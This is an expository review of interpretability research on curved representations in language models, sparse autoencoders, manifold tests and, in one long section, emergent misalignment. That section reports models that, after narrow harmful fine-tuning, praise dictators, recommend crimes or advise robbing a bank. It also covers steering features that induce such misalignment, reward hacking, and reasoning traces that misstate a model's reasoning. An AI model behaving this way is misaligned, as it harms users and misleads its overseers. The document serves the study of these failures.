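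An independent researcher repeated the experiments in 2026 and found the same curves, the same delayed recovery of the spread and the same advantage for curved steering. The original team had also trained linear probes for particular averages and reported that they could accurately estimate the probe for an average in between. But the estimates in the reproduction were much less accurate, even with the original team's code. The team had also reported that the arrangement of the probes used fewer dimensions at the last layer. That drop disappeared when the researcher trained the probes with a different optimizer, so it is at least partly an effect of the fitting method.

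### What "linear" has to mean

Circles and curves refute the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but the linear representation hypothesis doesn't have to include that claim. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic researcher Chris Olah admits that earlier definitions combined it with a separate claim, that features can be added together and made stronger or weaker by scaling. Olah considers the second claim much more important, because most existing methods would still work if some features were multidimensional, but if features didn't add, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret weights. Engels and colleagues accept the distinction and describe their circles as linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace.

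The revised hypothesis still restricts the possible shapes. If a feature gets stronger by scaling, its activation must move straight outwards from zero, so a circle of days becomes a cone, with the day as the angle and the strength as the distance from the tip. Engels and colleagues found roughly this shape in GPT-2. However, Sarfati and colleagues couldn't reconstruct the activations for every combination of average and spread by adding a point on one curve to a point on the other. This would count against addition if average and spread were separate features, but they could be two coordinates of a single two-dimensional feature, and the addition rule doesn't restrict how coordinates within a feature combine.

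Linear methods can also describe a curve in pieces. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Suppose the dictionary has eight directions spaced every 45 degrees around a circle. Any point on the circle is then an exact weighted sum of at most two neighbouring directions. The point at 20 degrees, for example, is about 0.60 times the direction at 0 degrees plus 0.48 times the direction at 45 degrees. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten features cover the curve of line counts. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in similar ways.

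In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders spread each curve over many partly redundant features, when ideally a small fixed group would span the flat subspace that contains the curve. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

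Someone who examined one of these features alone would probably misunderstand what it represents. Strengthening it could also push the activation off the curve, which may be one reason steering with single features is often unreliable. Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping features by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other. They recovered known structures for temperature, colour and political bias, and found another for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. In their comparison, grouping features by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked poorly.

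The dispute is partly about which description is more useful. Ten features and one curve can describe the same line counts, but the curve makes it much easier to see that a boundary head performs a rotation. Gurnee and colleagues still needed the features to find the curve. Their first attempt, with probes and interventions alone, failed because they didn't know that the model represents the count and the line width separately, or that it stores the width only at line breaks.

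### Information that a model doesn't use

Information that a probe can read from a model's activations may have no effect on the model's output. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, but it answered 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing days or months at random. Engels and colleagues also cite earlier work that found a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 in GPT-2, which played no causal role in how the model compared numbers.

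Even a very accurate probe can give the wrong impression of how a model stores something. A linear probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the model represents the count along a curve, and its boundary detection depends on that curve.

A correlation between probe accuracy and task performance also doesn't show that a model uses what the probe reads. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well linear probes can read the day, month and year from different models. In languages with plentiful training data, models whose dates are easier to read also do better at date arithmetic and time zones, but this may be because stronger models are better at both.

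The same work finds that days and months are less well organised than years, and attributes this to cues that depend on the language and date format. The shape of the representation could also lower the scores. If the twelve months were evenly spaced around a perfect circle, the best linear readout of the month's number would have an R² of only about 0.63, because December would be next to January. A low score could therefore come from months that are well organised on a circle as well as from months that are badly organised.

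Interventions are the best answer to this objection, but they establish different things. Engels and colleagues kept only the circle and averaged out everything else, which showed that the circle was nearly sufficient to set the starting day. Gurnee and colleagues removed the count, which showed that something in those six dimensions was necessary for predicting line breaks. Removing dimensions can also damage unrelated information stored in the same place, but this is unlikely to explain the result because other predictions barely changed.

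An intervention can also put a model into a state that no real input produces, and its behaviour may then reveal little about how it normally works. This is a good reason to prefer paths through activations that occur naturally. The "@@" experiment avoids the problem because the researchers changed only the text.

### From counting to programming

None of these experiments tested a broad capability such as programming, and their results are hard to extend to one. A curve in activation space represents a quantity that a model could use in a calculation, but a model can have the curve without being able to do the calculation. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic. Llama 3 8B has circles for both days and months, but it answers almost all the month questions correctly and only 59 per cent of the weekday questions. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B also do very badly on sums such as "5 +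 3 (mod 7)", although these are mathematically equivalent to the weekday questions. So even within one kind of arithmetic, a model with a suitable curve may solve a problem in one form and fail in another.

Some quantities in programming could plausibly lie on curves, such as indentation depth or the number of open brackets. Other parts of programming have no natural order. For example, there is no meaningful position halfway between a function called "save" and one called "sort". Sarfati and colleagues similarly wouldn't expect cats, dogs, horses and raccoons to form a continuous curve.

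Line-breaking already mixes both kinds of processing. The curves explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the space on the line, but the model also has to predict that the next word is "aluminum", which depends on the meaning of the text. Gurnee and colleagues described that prediction only in terms of separate features. They also didn't work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles words made of several tokens. Since parts of even this small task remain unexplained, a complete geometric account of programming is far off.

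The steering method also has practical limits. Wurgaft and colleagues knew the order of the days and letters in advance and measured only the next token. A program can run to thousands of tokens, and there is no agreed list of the quantities a model has to track to write one. Wurgaft and colleagues say that refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and persuasion still need testing. The structures that Bhalla and colleagues found for political bias and scientific uncertainty suggest that curves aren't limited to numbers and dates. But these concepts also vary by degrees, so these results don't show that the approach would work for an ability with many different parts.

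A more realistic test would start with one quantity in code, such as the number of open brackets. Researchers could look for a curve in the model's activations that represents this number, move the activations along it, and check whether the model closes the wrong number of brackets. They could also look for ordinary code that misleads the model into the same error, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "@@". If both experiments succeeded, the results would show how the model balances brackets, but not how it decides what the program should do.

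## Fine-tuning experiments: why behaviours change together

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour on subjects that were not in the fine-tuning data, whereas a curve for dates or line counts affects one narrow behaviour at a time. The best-studied case is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to do one thing badly starts to give harmful answers on many other subjects. Several geometric models offer a reason why many behaviours should change together, so this effect is a good test of them.

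### Insecure code and its side effects

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes. Models trained this way praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Betley's team found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and what it implied about its author's intentions evidently mattered.

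In the usual scoring method, another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence, which keeps gibberish out of the count.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but training it on correct answers didn't. After training on bad car maintenance advice, for example, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

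Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written answer, but the model still became broadly misaligned. They suggest that the training may draw on something the model already represents.

### Later replications

The effect exists in many newer models, but its size varies widely. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned. Among models trained on good answers from the same fields, the highest rate was 0.42 per cent, or one answer in 240.

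*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models and finds that their susceptibility spans almost the whole range of the measure. The two newest models, Google's Gemma 4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, though there was no consistent trend. Two of the other models lost more than five percentage points of capability during fine-tuning, so some of their bad answers may reflect incompetence.

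Betley's original dataset of insecure code produces emergent misalignment less reliably than the advice datasets. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), earlier researchers who tested the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on insecure code saw the effect only in the versions specialized for programming. Nadaf trained the ordinary 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on insecure code and found misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time. The rate was 4.5 to 8.0 per cent with the educational version of the code, so the control from the original experiment did not reduce misalignment in this model.

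Part of the variation comes from the form of the data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced on average 52.5 per cent less misalignment than the advice versions.

Recovery can be misleading too. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also seemed to show almost immediate recovery, but most of it came from a difference in response length. Once the team equalized the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

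### One shared direction

The simplest geometric explanation is that a single direction in activation space controls all the harmful behaviours, so training that pushes activations along it increases them all together. If so, models fine-tuned on different subjects should have nearly the same direction, and removing one model's direction from the other models' activations should also stop their harmful behaviours.

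To find such a direction, researchers average the activations for misaligned answers, average those for aligned answers, and subtract one average from the other. If v is the resulting direction, scaled to length one, they can remove it from an activation x by computing

$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

which leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues used this approach in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). As Li and colleagues report, the directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

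Those datasets all consisted of advice. Li and colleagues added datasets in other forms and averaged the similarities over all layers:

| Model | Datasets that produced the two directions | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice; risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice; insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Risky financial advice; insecure code | 0.18 |
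| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice; unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice; the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice; unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

In a space of 5,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.014 of zero, so 0.77 is very strong agreement. But the direction for medical advice is closer to the direction for a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos than to the direction for the same medical advice written as code. The shared direction therefore seems to depend at least as much on the form of the conversation as on the harmfulness of its content.

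Removing a direction can increase misalignment. Olmo 3.1, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing the direction found in that version at one layer lowered the rate to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction from the version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28 per cent. Li and colleagues rightly take this as evidence against a universal direction. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.04, so removing one takes away only about 0.2 per cent of the other's squared length. The rise must therefore have a cause other than the overlap between them. Perhaps the removed direction also carries information that normally helps prevent harmful answers.

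Individual features of a sparse autoencoder also control misalignment. Wang and colleagues started with 2.1 million features from GPT-4o and selected the 1,000 whose activity on 44 test questions rose most after harmful fine-tuning. They steered the model with each and kept the ten with the strongest effects. Adding the strongest feature, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in models fine-tuned on several datasets.

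Vetter and colleagues found similar features in open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. About a fifth of the features they had selected by meaning could produce misalignment. In the other three models, these features produced an average of 2.2 to 4.6 per cent misaligned answers at their best steering strength. The figure was 0.2 per cent or less for random features whose activity had also shifted, so the effect depends on which feature is steered.

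Three features in Gemma 2 9B each produced a different kind of harm. One made the model declare that the world should worship it, another made it lay down rules for how men and women should behave, and the third produced rhetoric about mobilizing the masses. The features that caused misalignment most effectively were not always the ones whose removal corrected it. Both findings fit a small region with several directions better than a single line.

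### An easier route through weight space

Perhaps the broad change is easier for training to reach than the narrow one. For example, suppose a model has two relevant weights, s, which affects every subject, and m, which affects only medicine. The harmfulness of its answers is 3s + m on medicine and 3s on any other subject. Both weights start at zero, and fine-tuning requires 3s + m = 1.

The narrow solution is s = 0 and m = 1. Gradient descent doesn't find it, because s has three times as much influence on the error as m and so changes three times as fast. Training ends at a broad solution, s = 0.3 and m = 0.1, where the model is 90 per cent as harmful on every other subject as on medicine. The broad solution is also closer to the start, at a distance of 0.32 compared with 1 for the narrow solution. Both fit the training data perfectly, so nothing in the data favours the broad one.

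According to Li and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) argues that broad misalignment is easier to induce in real models than misalignment confined to one task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to reach narrower solutions by varying the training schedule. They found no strong runs in which the model fitted the harmful data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. This supports the argument, although there may be narrow solutions that none of those schedules would reach.

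Nadaf found no flat direction in Qwen2.5-14B when testing whether "easy" could also mean that the original model's loss is flat along the broad direction, as it is along a smooth set of equivalent solutions. The loss rose with the square of the distance, as it does around an ordinary minimum, and the total curvature was about seven times that of a matched set of random directions. This fits the two-weight example quite well, because the shared weight there has three times the influence of the medical one, which makes the loss nine times as curved along it.

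Nadaf also measured the first weight update. An update on insecure code raised the relative probability of misaligned answers slightly more than an update on the same code with an educational framing. The difference was about 7 per cent of the effect the two updates had in common. The first updates also predicted which test questions' answers would change most during the next 375 steps, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. But an update on harmless chat pointed even more strongly towards misaligned answers than one on insecure code did. The first update therefore mostly predicts how easily each question's answers change under any training.

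Arturi and colleagues (2025) looked for the common cause in the weights. The title of their study, cited by Li and colleagues, describes "shared parameter subspaces" in emergently misaligned models. Shared directions are less surprising in copies of one pretrained model, and they don't show that training needs those directions. When Nadaf kept the weight updates out of a subspace associated with misalignment, the model became misaligned at almost the same rate (26.6 per cent instead of 26.7), so training could evidently produce the same behaviour without that subspace.

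### A space of characters

A language model learns from text by and about many kinds of people. Knowing what else a character would do helps the model predict what that character will say next. Training on malicious code might therefore lead a model to adopt a malicious character, along with that character's views on dictators and crime. If this explanation is right, directions for characters should exist before harmful fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned model should acquire traits that tend to belong to the same character.

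After Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers, the reasoning steps it wrote before answering sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. The original model more often referred to its role as ChatGPT. But models can write inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning, so the steering results are stronger evidence that the persona feature affects behaviour.

Runjin Chen and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, introduced *persona vectors* in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, which starts from a plain description of a trait and then subtracts averages, as for the misalignment directions. Chen's team obtained one such vector using instructions to be evil or kind. Subtracting the vector while the model runs can suppress the trait. Li and colleagues recount that Chen's team also found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models along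 persona vectors in ways that could account for emergent misalignment.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three language models to play 275 roles, such as consultant, teenager, ghost and hive mind. They collected 1,200 answers for each role and averaged the activations of those that fitted the role. When they applied PCA to these averages, between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70 per cent of the variance. The leading component ran from fantastical characters to roles such as analyst and reviewer, and the models' ordinary assistant character was close to one end. The roles' positions along this component were similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92.

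The choice of data may have made this component more prominent. When a model still described itself as an AI while playing a role, the team averaged those answers separately from the ones in which it fully took on the role. Many roles therefore contributed two points that differed in how much of the assistant character remained. This adds variation along this component, but it can't explain why ghosts and analysts are at opposite ends. The list of roles also came from another language model, so the count of 4 to 19 applies only to this list.

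Lu and colleagues found nearly identical components in the pretrained-only version of Gemma 2 27B, which suggests that the character space comes from ordinary text. However, they gave this version answers written by the finished model, which may explain part of the similarity. Steering the finished models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more willing to take on other identities. Keeping activations within their normal range along the axis reduced harmful responses in conversations where the model had slipped out of the assistant character. These experiments concern slips during a conversation, which needn't have the same cause as misalignment from fine-tuning.

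Nadaf's experiments connect characters to fine-tuning more closely. Nadaf gave the original Qwen2.5-14B answers in four subjects, each presented twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as careful. Each answer's wording stayed the same, so the differences in activations came only from the description. For each subject, a four-dimensional subspace captured the main differences. The overlap between these subspaces averaged 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random subspaces would score 0.0008.

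When this subspace was removed throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the reckless direction to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give bad medical advice, so it had no narrow behaviour to generalize. The removal result therefore doesn't establish that the character causes the misalignment, or explain why the narrow behaviour generalizes. Nadaf also tested only one model.

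### Is it really one character?

Li and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness of a fine-tuned model's answers depends on the subject of the question. They took 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each prompt's activation was from the average activation of the training data. Fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If fine-tuning simply switched the model to an evil character, the subject should matter little.

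That figure exaggerates how predictable individual prompts are. The team sorted the prompts by distance, averaged their harmfulness in groups of up to 20, and reported the result from the best layer for each model. Averaging in groups of 20 would turn a correlation of −0.25 for single prompts into one of about −0.75. In the three advice datasets, the nearer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to produce a harmful answer.

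The team then compared this with models instructed to act evil. The average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code but only −0.08 with the instruction, and they conclude that emergent misalignment is not a change of character. But the correlation with the instruction differed greatly between models. It was +0.69 for Gemma 3 and −0.66 for Olmo, slightly stronger than Olmo's −0.65 after fine-tuning. The results do count against a complete change of character that affects every conversation equally, but they are compatible with a model that has learned to play the character mainly in conversations like those it trained on.

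*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to play different characters in general, as well as favouring malicious ones. In its experiments, fine-tuned models gave less stable answers when asked the same question repeatedly in the same role.

### Many separate skills

The main alternative to these continuous spaces is that a model's abilities are a long list of separate skills. Eric Michaud and colleagues call the units of this list *quanta* in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). In their account, each quantum is a piece of knowledge or a skill that a network either has or lacks, and networks learn the most useful ones first. A model's average error can still fall smoothly as the model grows, because the average combines thousands of small, sudden drops.

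To look for quanta in a language model, the team grouped tokens by their *gradients*. A token's gradient has one number per weight, which measures how much the error on that token would change if the weight changed slightly. If two predictions use the same mechanism, adjusting it should affect both, so their gradients should point in similar directions. For example, in a network with three weights, the gradients (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so their tokens belong in the same group. The gradient (0, 0, 5) is at right angles to both, so its token belongs to another skill.

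The team applied this method to 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and divided them into 400 clusters. Many clusters made sense. In one, the model continued numbered sequences, although the numbers differed. In most clusters, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a consistent reason.

This is evidence that gradients contain information about skills, but the method divides any data into 400 clusters, whether or not there are 400 skills. It also assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill, which the team considers unrealistic. The theory predicts that cluster size should fall with rank, with a slope of about −1.08 when both are on logarithmic scales. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and noisy artificial data gave similar curves.

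*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports part of the theory by deriving a similar distribution of subtasks from the structure of data, but it suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast errors fall with more training steps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) improves on the clustering. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, plots of the error over time showed separate skills for different digits, but the skill of carrying became visible only after the method split the learning by gradient direction.

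Even distinct skills may not occupy separate parts of a network. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks on two unrelated groups of artificial tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least for the first group. After some retraining on the first group, the networks often retained some ability on the other, though this varied a lot between runs. They also deleted parts of Llama 3.2 1B to make a smaller model that would predict only Python code, but did not find a separable set of Python neurons. After some further training, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python.

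Skills can also depend on one another. In another of their experiments, 27 of 40 networks learned a difficult combined task when the training data included its four simpler parts, and none of 40 did when the data contained only the combined task. Behaviours could therefore change together because they share neurons or because one is a component of another. Shared neurons alone would explain haphazard side effects, such as a medical model getting worse at geography, but not why bad medical advice should go with praise for dictators.

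The discrete account better explains why misalignment spreads unevenly. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, criticism and summarizing), and fine-tuned a model on each combination. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. For example, a model trained to tutor badly in medicine also tutored badly in finance. In an artificial language that the team fully controlled, misalignment also spread more widely for tasks that the model had learned well, although this comparison included only six tasks. They suggest that a well-learned task uses the same computation for every subject.

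### Behaviours that occur together in text

Perhaps the behaviours change together because they occur together in the training text. In stories, people who sabotage others' work are often cruel in other ways, and any good predictor of text will learn this pattern, whatever its internal geometry.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning models on these documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. This weakens the text explanation less than it seems to, because a story about a villain only shows a model how villains behave, which it has presumably already learned. A harmful answer given by the assistant is also evidence that the assistant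 itself is a villain.

Changing the associations in the text while keeping the harmful training the same would give better evidence. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes earlier research that did something close to this with reward hacking, or cheating to earn a high score. The researchers used documents written like pretraining text to break the link between reward hacking and broader bad behaviour, and the broad misalignment disappeared. This result is hard to explain if misalignment spreads only because of the mechanics of fine-tuning.

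Askin and colleagues also changed the pretraining data. In their artificial language, every task had two valid kinds of answer, one of which they arbitrarily called "misaligned". They pretrained models on data with a misaligned share of 32.5 to 100 per cent, trained them all to give the aligned kind, and then fine-tuned them on misaligned answers in a single combination of subject and task. For the hardest task, spread to other subjects rose from about 7 to 15 per cent as the misaligned share of the pretraining data increased. For the easiest task, it stayed between 15 and 18 per cent. The pretraining data can therefore affect how far the behaviour spreads, but it can spread even when the text contains no villainous characters. The behaviour here is only a different way of doing a task, which is much simpler than a moral character.

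### Explanation or description

Some of these accounts are compatible. A model may learn from text that certain traits go together, and it may encode them along a common direction, which may make it easy for fine-tuning to change them all. In the two-weight example, the geometry explains why training on medicine affects other subjects, but pretraining would have to explain why the shared weight has three times the influence of the medical one.

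A direction calculated from a model's misaligned answers does little more than describe them. Steering adds evidence that the direction can cause the answers. To explain why behaviours change together, the geometry should also predict, before fine-tuning, which ones will change. Li and colleagues' distances do this to some extent, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that activations from before the harmful training can predict detailed alignment scores after it. But prompts with similar activations usually also have similar wording and subjects, so similarities in the text could explain these predictions equally well.

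An experiment could test whether behaviours change together because of the model's geometry or because of its training text by varying each separately. Researchers could pretrain small models on stories about invented people, some of whom give customers the wrong change and some of whom insult strangers. In one collection of stories, the same people would do both. In the other, each habit would be just as common, but people with one habit would be no more likely to have the other. During pretraining, the researchers could add a penalty that pushes the models' directions for the two habits apart or together. They would then fine-tune every model only on giving the wrong change and count the insults.

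| Habits in the stories | Directions in the model | Insults if only the text matters | Insults if the directions matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occur together | No penalty | Many | Many |
| Occur together | Pushed apart | Many | Few |
| Independent | No penalty | Few | Few |
| Independent | Pushed together | Few | Many |

The second and fourth rows would answer the question, provided the penalty changes nothing else. Models trained on the same stories should be equally good at predicting whether a person who gives the wrong change will also insult someone. If they aren't, the penalty has changed what they know about the text. The researchers would also have to check that the link hadn't moved to another layer or a different set of directions. When Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights to remove the subspace for reckless speakers, the misalignment survived. In the clearest case, about 97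 per cent of the structure that carried it formed again inside the cleared subspace.

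## Tests of the manifold assumption, and patterns that imitate manifolds

Most researchers who study curves inside models assume that activations lie on or near a smooth set, then look for its shape. This is risky, because a curve-fitting method returns a curve for any data, and PCA can turn ordinary similarity between neighbours into an arc or a loop. A few researchers have tested the assumption directly in activation space, including on *token embeddings*, the fixed lists of numbers that a language model looks up for each token before any further processing.

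### Counting neighbours

A strip of paper is 100 centimetres long, 1 centimetre wide and evenly covered with tiny dots. We count the dots within a certain radius of one in the middle. Increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 centimetres multiplies the count by four, because the circle still fits inside the strip and its area grows with the square of the radius. Increasing it from 10 to 20 centimetres only doubles the count, because the circle already covers the full width. On a d-dimensional manifold, the count grows like the radius to the power d, so a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius has a slope of d. For the strip, the slope is 2 at small radii and 1 at large ones.

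In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) used these slopes to test the embeddings of four language models. On a manifold without edges, the slope should stay constant at any radius below the reach, so a significant change is evidence against a manifold. A narrow strip would fail this test even though it is not very irregular, so they also tested a looser hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall as the radius grows but not to rise.

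| Model | Tokens | Tokens where the slope changes | Tokens where it rises | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The tests used a significance threshold of 0.001. Without a correction for the number of tokens, chance alone would produce about 50 slope changes in GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 in the other two models, close to the totals in the table. Robinson and colleagues say their p-values account for multiple testing, so the totals are convincing only if that correction covered all the tokens. The most extreme cases are stronger evidence. GPT-2's smallest p-value, about 3 in 100 million, is still only 0.0014 after multiplying by the number of tokens.

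The team's other argument is that the estimated dimension varies greatly from token to token, whereas a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. For GPT-2, the middle half of the small-radius estimates runs from 20 to 531. But such high estimates are fragile. If the number of tokens within a given radius really grew like the radius to the power 389, a radius only 3 per cent larger would take in more tokens than GPT-2 has. For Llemma, at least three quarters of the estimates equal 4,096, the dimension of the whole space, so the method had probably reached its limit.

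A rejection can also mean that the set is smooth but sharply curved. The team estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens, and a manifold with tighter bends than they allowed for could still fit the data. They suggest that some irregular tokens reflect words with several uses, such as "monitor", which can be a noun or a verb. Many ordinary English words also have several uses, so testing this explanation requires comparing the irregular tokens with those that passed. The team also expects less stable answers to prompts that contain irregular tokens, and proves that under certain conditions most transformers would carry singularities through to the output. However, their experiments measured only the embeddings.

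### Pieces of different dimension

A balloon on a string is a two-dimensional surface joined to a one-dimensional string at a knot. Such a set, made of smooth pieces that may have different dimensions, is called a *stratified space*. As a circle expands around a point on the string near the knot, the number of neighbours inside it grows slowly at first, then faster once the circle reaches the balloon. Robinson's team looked for this kind of rise in slope.

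*Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) searches for such pieces in the embedding space of language models. It trains several small "experts", each of which describes a point as a combination of a few directions, up to a limit that differs between experts. A gate sets how much each expert contributes for a given point. The results fit a collection of pieces with different dimensions better than one smooth manifold. But the different limits were built into the method, so it might divide many other datasets in the same way. The paper leaves the mathematics of the pieces to later work. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which the representations of one concept are spread over several manifolds.

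If activations are stratified, they have no single dimension. For a balloon tied to a string, with half the data on each, the average dimension would be 1.5, which is wrong for both. No single set of coordinates works around the knot either, because locating a point takes one number on the string and two on the balloon. Any path between the two has to pass through the knot, where it may have to turn a corner, so a smooth curve fitted across the join could leave the set.

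The usual methods still work within each piece, so the curves for dates and line counts could be smooth parts of a larger set that is not a manifold.

### One smooth manifold per layer

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) instead models the activations at each layer as a single smooth, connected manifold. Mabrok and Robinson's team mostly studied different objects, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Robinson's team studied the vocabulary, with one point per token before any processing. Mabrok studied tokens in running text after at least one layer of processing, when the same word has a different activation in each context. Mabrok suggests that the processing produces the manifold. But Mabrok's formal hypothesis also places the token embeddings on a smooth manifold at the input, which Robinson's team rejects.

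Mabrok recorded about 1,800 activations per layer in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. The estimated dimension of the activations peaked at 19 to 22 in the middle layers and then fell towards the output. The full activation spaces had 768 to 2,048 dimensions. The estimated curvature was low.

These results are compatible with a smooth manifold, but they don't test for one, since the estimators give a number for any cloud of points. The estimates also rise and fall between layers, which fits the hypothesis poorly, because Mabrok treats each layer as a smooth, reversible map from one manifold onto the next, and such a map can't change the dimension. Pictures of the final layer show well-separated clusters, whereas a connected manifold should have points between them. This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because the method used to make the pictures can exaggerate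 gaps.

### Why estimates of dimension disagree

Mabrok's main estimate uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and to its second-nearest, r₂:

$$\hat{k} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln (r_{i2}/r_{i1})}$$

On a line, the logarithm of the ratio of the two distances averages 1, so the second neighbour is typically 2.7 times as far away as the nearest one. In 20 dimensions, the average is 0.05, so the second neighbour is only about 5 per cent farther away. Small errors in the distances can therefore change a high estimate of the dimension considerably.

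The estimate also depends on the number of points. If the strip of paper has only 20 dots, most neighbours are several centimetres apart along its length, and the estimate will be close to 1. With 20,000 dots, neighbours are less than a millimetre apart in any direction, and the estimate will be close to 2. Both estimates are reasonable at their own scales. But if the strip is really a line blurred by noise, collecting more data moves the estimate away from the correct value of 1.

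In higher dimensions, even thousands of points are sparse. If 1,800 points fill a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a point's nearest neighbour is typically at least 0.8 away, while two random points are about 1.8 apart. No neighbourhood in such a sample is really local, so the estimate reflects the overall shape of the cloud more than whether it is smooth up close. Such estimates also tend to be too low, because so many points are near the edges.

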